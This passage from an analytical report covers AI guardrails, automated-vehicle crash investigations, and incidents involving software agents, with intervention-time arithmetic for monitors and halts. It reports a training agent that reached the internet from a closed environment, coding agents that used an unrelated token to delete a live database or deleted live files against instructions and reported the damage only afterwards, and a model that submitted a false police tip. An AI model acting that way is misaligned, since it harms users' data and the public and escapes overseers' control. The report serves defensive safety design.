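Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by having seven models predict, from the beginnings of recorded runs, whether a particular later action would break a rule. The later action was up to six actions ahead in the workflows and up to three in the household tasks. For several models, the share of risky actions caught dropped sharply after the first action, even though overall accuracy held up. Accuracy can hide such a drop because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time and misses every risk. Not every model declined, and some did better again at longer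 horizons.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecast's explanation with unrelated text in the enforced setting. Qwen's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without faithful use of the forecast. But the forecaster's verdict of risky or not risky stayed in place, so the guardrail could still block dangerous actions. The result suggests that the verdict produced the safety gain and that the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish its task. For Gemini, however, the unrelated text lowered both scores.

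Two other changes affected the verdict. One reversed it, so that the guardrail blocked actions it had judged safe and passed those it had judged risky. The other replaced the forecast with a trial run of the action in a separate copy of the system. Each cell lists adherence first, then completion.

| Basis of the verdict | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
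| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Trial run | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed forecast produced the highest adherence for every model because the agents got almost nothing done. An adherence score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

### Jumps, poor forecasts and poor use of them

Pandya and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they tested different things. ReGuard learned from outcomes in the same kind of simulation in which it was later tested, with a numerical margin at every step. Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models not specially trained as guardrails, so their results do not show that trained systems such as JANUS fail. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack reliable simulators, and they offer no formal guarantee.

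The trial runs help separate the possible causes of failure, because each one shows what the exact command does, even if a similar command has very different effects. If unpredicted jumps had caused most of the violations, trial runs should have prevented many of them. Adherence rose by 10 points for Gemini, so poor forecasts of some kind were a large part of its problem. Adherence did not rise at all for Qwen and GLM. Their remaining violations must have other causes, such as rules that the trial run did not check or agents that ignored its result in later actions.

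Xiong and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving their guardrail a summary of what actually happened next. On the long computer tasks, attacks succeeded 21.1% of the time with a guardrail trained without forecasting, 7.5% with the guardrail's own forecasts and 5.3% with the true future. Better forecasts could therefore prevent less than a third of the attacks that succeeded with the guardrail's own forecasts. Rewarding summaries only for matching the future was not enough either, since 19.5% of attacks still succeeded.

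Neither Pandya and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of discontinuity in their experiments. Doing so would require pairs of nearly identical commands with opposite effects, like the pairs of maze scenes that differed only in the position of one block. If a guardrail recognised the danger of deleting `/reports` when the path stood alone but missed it in the mistyped command, the likely cause would be that command's similarity to a safe one.

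A designer can limit the damage from such a command without predicting it. A cap on transfers limits losses from the bank account, and permissions limit which files the agent can delete. If the agent may delete files only inside "old", the mistyped command still deletes everything in that folder but nothing outside it.

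## What crash investigations of automated vehicles show

Unlike the tests so far, in which researchers chose the jumps, crash investigations record unplanned jumps on public roads. Investigators can establish the order of events and the decisions the software logged, such as when it detected a person, where it predicted she would go and when it sent a braking command.

Crash investigations cannot give a failure rate, because investigators study the crash and not the many similar encounters that ended harmlessly. Investigators also do not check whether the software met the conditions of a safety proof, so their findings do not test the theorem. The company whose car crashed supplies much of the data and many of the simulations of what might have prevented the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends improvements, but does not assign blame.

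### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, had been travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead. The car in the earlier braking example needs 27 m to stop from that speed.

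The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from one position, so it repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
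| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

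The sensors tracked the woman as she walked, up until the impact, but the system abruptly changed its classification of her several times, and each change reset its prediction of her path. The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Discovering this gap did not require more test driving, since Uber's operators told NTSB that they routinely met such people.

When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from the woman. The road surface allowed braking at about 9 m/s², which could have stopped the car in about 21 m if the brakes had acted instantly. But two design choices made the software's braking almost useless:

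- It suppressed emergency braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over.
- It limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² per second. Even without the one-second pause, the car would still have hit the woman at about 15 m/s. The actual impact speed was 39 mph (17 m/s).

With these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, so braking had to begin more than two seconds before impact.

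The operator was supposed to intervene in emergencies, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system braked only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car gave her time to get clear in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three,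 the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Both results may be optimistic, because Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and Uber tested software it had revised after the crash.

Driving more slowly would have helped, but perhaps not enough by itself. Uber later limited its tests to 25 mph (11 m/s). At that speed, a warning of 1.2 seconds leaves about 13 m. The car would have needed 16 m to stop under the old braking limits, even without the pause, but only about 11 m with the faster increase in braking that Uber later allowed. A model of hidden road users would have made no difference, because NTSB found that there was a clear line of sight from the operator's seat to the woman throughout the last 5.6 seconds.

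### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports by a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise had hired. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients also included GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. This weakens the report as evidence about the companies' conduct more than it does the timings from the car's data.

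The woman was crossing against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her after she had left the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. About two seconds later she re-entered the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of the car and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Cruise car was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s).

This time the woman's actual motion changed abruptly when the Nissan hit her, and she moved in a way that a person on foot does not. Exponent found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would still have prevented any contact. This fits the earlier braking example, where a car at the Cruise car's speed needs about 5 m to stop. The Cruise car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, with roughly 2 m left, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

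The software also lost track of the woman two seconds before the impact and detected her only intermittently after that. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan had already been consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.

The next failure came after the car had stopped. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software chose between staying stopped and pulling over, based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The woman was under the car, whose body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged her about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected during the manoeuvre. The car stopped for good only after its software detected a spinning wheel, without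 detecting that a person was trapped.

In hybrid-systems terms, the collision switched the system into a new mode, and the software misidentified that mode. The software had less than a second to avoid the impact, but it had no such time limit once the car had stopped. If the car had stayed there until a person had checked the scene, it would not have dragged the woman. Backup-plan filters often treat a stopped car as the safe end of a plan, but Cruise's fallback moved a car that had already stopped. Pulling over reduces the risk that other vehicles will hit a car that blocks a lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

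A slower approach might have prevented the first impact too. The car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A car that had slowed would have been farther back when she returned to its lane. As in Tempe, the woman was in plain view, so a model of hidden road users would not have helped.

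Exponent found no hardware or software faults, and the Uber car had not reported any sensor or system failures, so both crashes arose largely from what the designs left out. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that without a software update, its cars might have had a similar crash that could seriously injure someone once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

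### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, describes five cars queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo car, then crossed the road quickly between her car and a large SUV in front of it. She reported minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US vehicle-safety regulator, gives a slightly different account, in which she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

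The girl became visible abruptly because the cars hid her until she was close to the Waymo car's path. Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Neither account gives her distance when she came into view. If the car braked like the one in the earlier example, Waymo's speeds imply that she was then about 4 m ahead, roughly 0.7 seconds before contact.

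A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. That difference is 289 − 36 = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 225 for stopping from 15 mph. With the same reaction time and braking, a car at 15 mph would therefore have stopped short of the point of contact. The 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 m before the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph. This calculation relies on Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance, but a slower car would have arrived later and met her at a different point in her crossing.

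Hard braking was already the right fallback, and it removed almost nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph in the same situation. But the comparison leaves out how a careful driver might have avoided the situation. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which compares Waymo's software with a human model in reconstructed fatal crashes, explicitly distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding to one, and examines only the response. Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a newer model that also serves as a benchmark for avoiding collisions.

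NHTSA's investigation covers whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA also asked Waymo how its software handles school zones and detects groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account.

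### Slowing down for people out of sight

A filter that plans under occlusion assumes that someone, such as a child, may emerge at any moment from behind anything that blocks the sensors' view, so it limits the car's speed before anyone appears.

Suppose the hidden edge is s metres to the side of the car's path, and nobody behind it moves faster than w metres per second. A person who emerges there needs at least s/w seconds to reach the path. To avoid hitting her, the car must either stop before the point where she crosses or get its front past that point before she arrives.

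In s/w seconds, a car at speed v travels v·s/w metres, so it gets past in time if the crossing point is no further away than that. It can stop if the point is at least its stopping distance away, which is vτ + v²/2a for a delay τ and braking a. One of the two is always possible if v·s/w is at least as large as the stopping distance, which gives

v ≤ 2a · (s/w − τ).

The table assumes the braking and delay from the earlier example (8 m/s² and 0.1 s) and a child running at 3 m/s. The last column shows how much longer it takes to drive a kilometre of road lined with parked cars than it would at 25 mph.

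| Gap between hidden edge and car's path | Highest safe speed | Extra time per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.7 m/s (8 mph) | 178 s |
| 1.5 m | 6.4 m/s (14 mph) | 67 s |
| 2 m | 9.1 m/s (20 mph) | 21 s |
| 3 m | 14.4 m/s (32 mph) | None |

The time lost therefore depends heavily on the gap, and a car that can move half a metre further from the parked cars recovers much of it. At the 17 mph of the Santa Monica crash, the rule would require a gap of about 1.7 m. The rule only protects people from being hit by the front of the car, since a child could still run into its side.

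The rule restores a bound on how fast the safety margin can change. The margin no longer drops suddenly when the child appears, because the filter's calculation already allows for her. The earlier proof for unmapped surroundings covered only stationary objects, but this rule also covers moving people, as long as none of them moves faster than w.

The designer still has to choose w, and a very cautious choice can stop the car. With a gap of 1.5 m, allowing for a cyclist at 6 m/s cuts the speed limit to 2.4 m/s, and allowing for anything that moves at 15 m/s cuts it to zero. The designer therefore has to judge who could plausibly be behind each obstacle. Slowing down only where children are likely, such as outside a school at drop-off time, delays the car far less, but then the car's safety elsewhere depends on how rarely a child runs out.

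## What incidents with fast software agents show

In the three crashes, speed and distance limited the software to a few seconds at most to act. When a software agent deletes files or places orders, the time available depends on how fast computers carry out its commands and whether anyone can undo the result.

### Intervention time

Intervention time runs from the first harmful action until the harm stops growing:

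intervention time = detection + decision + halt

Detection ends when an alert goes off, decision ends when a person or program orders a stop, and the halt ends when the harmful process is no longer running. A monitor prevents irreversible harm only if these three stages together take less time than the harm takes to occur.

An incident at OpenAI shows how long each part of an intervention can take. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that should have been closed. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.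 Instant detection would have shortened the time from that first query to the shutdown by only about 7%.

OpenAI has since described a central halt system for its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay arises because the system checks a job's permission to run whenever the job requests more output from the model, and a cache can keep an old permission valid for a while. If the halt system fails, it refuses all requests.

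The 35 seconds cover only the halt. A monitor can pause some jobs automatically, but others need a human decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI stops a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In those cases, the decision can take about fifty times as long as the halt.

### The PocketOS deletion

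PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. A day after the company lost its customer database, its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

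1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database.

Crane writes that this took nine seconds, but doesn't say when the timing started and ended. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which confirms that the request came from an agent, ran immediately and could not be undone by the customer. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Ten minutes is quick for a person, but it is about 67 times as long as the nine seconds available to intervene.

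The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed them, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered the data.

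The loss was therefore reversible, but only by Railway, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane's post says customers were working again from the old backup by then, with three months of bookings missing, although Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes this as a 30-hour outage. Mallett also states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

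They also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, and concedes that Railway's setup process made it hard to see which kind to choose. Even a project token, as Abdelwahab describes it, would confine the agent to one project without restricting its actions there, and Crane needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

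Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the action. The request itself is much better established, since both companies confirm it.

### The deletion of 48,218 files

Reports of the September 2026 deletion rely on one developer's account. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces that account to a Reddit post that is no longer online. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

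A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analysed old stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the developer's name for a test copy of the project.

An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the deletion followed these links into the live project as if they were real folders.

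According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were the live files reported in headlines. The script also damaged the project's Git folder, where the version-control program Git stores earlier versions of each file. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents needed to restore them were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

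The script deleted 48,000 live files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Even if a monitor had noticed the first wrong deletion and ordered a stop instantly, a halt that took 35 seconds would have let the script delete about 16,000 live files. This figure assumes that the script deleted live files and old mirror files in a steady mix. The loss would have been about 18,900 if it deleted only live files during those 35 seconds, and about 11,500 if it also deleted all the old mirror files in that time. To keep the loss below 100 files, detection, decision and halt would have had to take about 0.2 seconds in total.

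OpenAI built its halt system for its own research jobs, so the 35 seconds are only a rough comparison here. Such a system might not have stopped this deletion, because it works by blocking further output from the model, and a script that is already running doesn't need any. To stop the script, a monitor would have had to end it or block its access to the disk.

### One command or many steps

At PocketOS, one request caused the whole loss. A monitor that checks the agent's commands would have found an intact database before the request and none after it. Checking more often would not have helped, for the same reason that faster sampling cannot remove a jump in a barrier proof. The only warning signs came earlier, when the agent searched unrelated files for a token. A monitor could have reacted to that search, but neither account records how much time it would have had before the deletion.

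The September deletion also took the agent only one command, which started a script, but the script carried out a series of 55,550 deletions on the disk. A guardrail that reads commands had one chance to prevent the loss, whereas a monitor in the file system could have intervened partway through. Whether a monitor can detect harm as it accumulates therefore depends partly on where the monitor is placed.

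Someone or something still has to notice gradual harm. In a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports that they asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, and it began deleting files across the whole drive instead. The user noticed only when error messages appeared for files the agent had no permission to delete, and put the loss at 700 GB. No one else has confirmed this report either, but the problem it describes is late detection rather than speed.

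Detection took far longer in a case that Anthropic described in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though detection alone may have taken less time. The tip was marked as spam, which probably limited the harm, but Anthropic's monitoring played no part in that. Halting the model sooner after it submitted the form could not have withdrawn the tip.

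### Knight Capital in 2012

The best-documented case of software causing harm faster than people could respond happened at Knight Capital, a large US stock trading firm, before language-model agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the firm flooded the market with orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in a 2013 order against the firm.

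Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before the incident, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. The setting that switched on a new function on the other seven servers reactivated an obsolete function on the eighth. The old function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending smaller orders to exchanges.

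The router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in stocks it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion in stocks it did not own. The firm lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight could have caught the error before the market opened, because its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it. But the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. One attempt to fix the problem then made it worse, because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function began to run there too.

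The loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes, so a halt that took 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. A limit on positions could have kept the loss much smaller. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, and at their average rate of growth they exceeded it in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.

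The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers' systems to check orders before they reach the market and reject any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. Such a check does not depend on losses growing slowly, because it compares each order with the credit or capital still available. The rule was already in force when Knight failed but did not prevent the failure, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

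### Trading halts

Exchanges also deal with slow human decisions by stopping trading first and deciding what to do afterwards. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading in all stocks for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. For individual stocks, exchanges block trades outside a band around the stock's recent average price. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, they pause trading in it for five minutes.

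A simple threshold triggers the halt, so nobody has to understand the problem first. People can then take minutes to investigate without further trades adding to the loss. The exchange enforces the halt, so it also works on a trading program whose owner has lost control of it. Similarly, a file system that refuses deletions would have stopped the September script even if the agent's own software could not.

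A computer could, for example, pause any program after 100 deletions and ask the user whether to continue. In September, this would have limited the loss to at most 100 live files. It would also have interrupted the legitimate deletion of the old mirror, which contained 7,332 files, but answering one question would have been a minor inconvenience.

Stopping can itself cause harm. Investors who need cash cannot sell during a trading halt, and traders may rush to sell before the market reaches the threshold that triggers one. A program that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable. A halt also works only if its trigger is based on the right quantity. A firm can build up a ruinous position across many stocks without moving any single price far enough to trigger a halt based on prices.

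### Measures that do not need gradual change

Several measures limit or undo an action, so they do not depend on a monitor reacting in time. The table gives each measure's likely effect on the three largest losses.

| Measure | PocketOS | The 48,218 files | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before execution | Prevents the loss if the reviewer can see that the volume is live | Helps only if the reviewer notices the junctions | Too slow for individual orders |
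| Narrow permissions | Prevent the loss | Prevent the loss if they apply to each file's real location | Little help, since the router had to send orders |
| Delayed or reversible deletion | Prevents permanent loss | Prevents permanent loss | Does not apply to trades |
| Rate limits and caps | No help against one request | Prevent most of the loss | Prevent most of the loss |
| Separate backups | Restore all but recent changes | Restore all but recent changes | No help |

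Crane wants any destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a phone. But approving 500 commands a day at 20 seconds each would take someone almost three hours. In another forum thread about a deletion, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user complains that even with Cursor's list of permitted commands, almost everything still needs manual confirmation. Users who tire of this may approve commands without reading them or turn the checks off. Requiring confirmation also breaks automated systems that rely on requests running immediately, as they always had through Railway's interface.

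Requiring human approval only for dangerous commands saves time, but something has to identify those commands, and the tests of forecasting guardrails showed how unreliable that can be. A human reviewer can miss the danger too. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that did not show whether it held live data. In September, a reviewer would have seen a script for deleting an old copy, which was what the job called for. To be useful, an approval request has to show what the command would affect, for example by giving the name of the database or the real location of every file.

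Permissions can prevent a loss even if no one recognises a command as dangerous. They have to be technical limits, because written instructions did not prevent either deletion. PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive commands, and the agent in September had instructions to leave the originals alone. Narrow permissions take work to set up, and an agent with too few of them gets stuck. Everything inside the permitted area also remains exposed.

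A limit that checks only a file's apparent location can miss links such as junctions, and would have allowed the September script to continue. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files a command can reach, but Antipov points out that it does not run on Windows without an added Linux layer. These safeguards also need to be tested where a failure does no harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports an incident in which the test itself destroyed the data.

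Delaying deletion gives people more time to respond without requiring them to react faster. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but not those deleted through its API, which the agent used. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so the database would have been easy to restore if the delay had already applied to the API.

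The provider has to store unwanted data for two more days, and customers who want something gone at once must wait. Willison's *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* summarises the argument that marking single database records as deleted, so that they can be restored, makes every other query more complicated and error-prone. Keeping deleted records in a separate table avoids much of this. Neither delayed nor reversible deletion helps if nobody notices the loss in time, and 48 hours would have been far too short for a problem that took two months to detect and report. Delayed deletion also cannot restore files that an agent overwrites or recall messages it sends.

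A rate limit restores the kind of bound that safety proofs use by capping how fast the loss can grow. If the owner can tolerate losing 100 files and an intervention takes 35 seconds, the limit must be about three deletions a second. At that rate, clearing the 7,332 files of the old mirror would have taken about 43 minutes instead of 14 seconds. If a person also needs up to 30 minutes to decide, the limit drops to one file every 18 seconds, and the same job takes 37 hours. A rate limit is therefore practical only if the decision to intervene is fast and automatic. It also treats all files alike, even though the only important file may be among the first 100 deleted.

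Separate backups protect against the widest range of mistakes, including ones no monitor detects at the time, but they have to be out of the agent's reach. In September, the Git history was inside the project folder, so it was deleted along with the files it was meant to protect. At PocketOS, Crane thought the backups had disappeared with the volume, but Railway had copies at another site that the agent couldn't reach.

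Backups need storage and maintenance, and restoring one loses everything since it was made, so an hourly backup risks up to an hour of work. Restoring can also take long enough to cause harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing them from payment records, calendars and emails.
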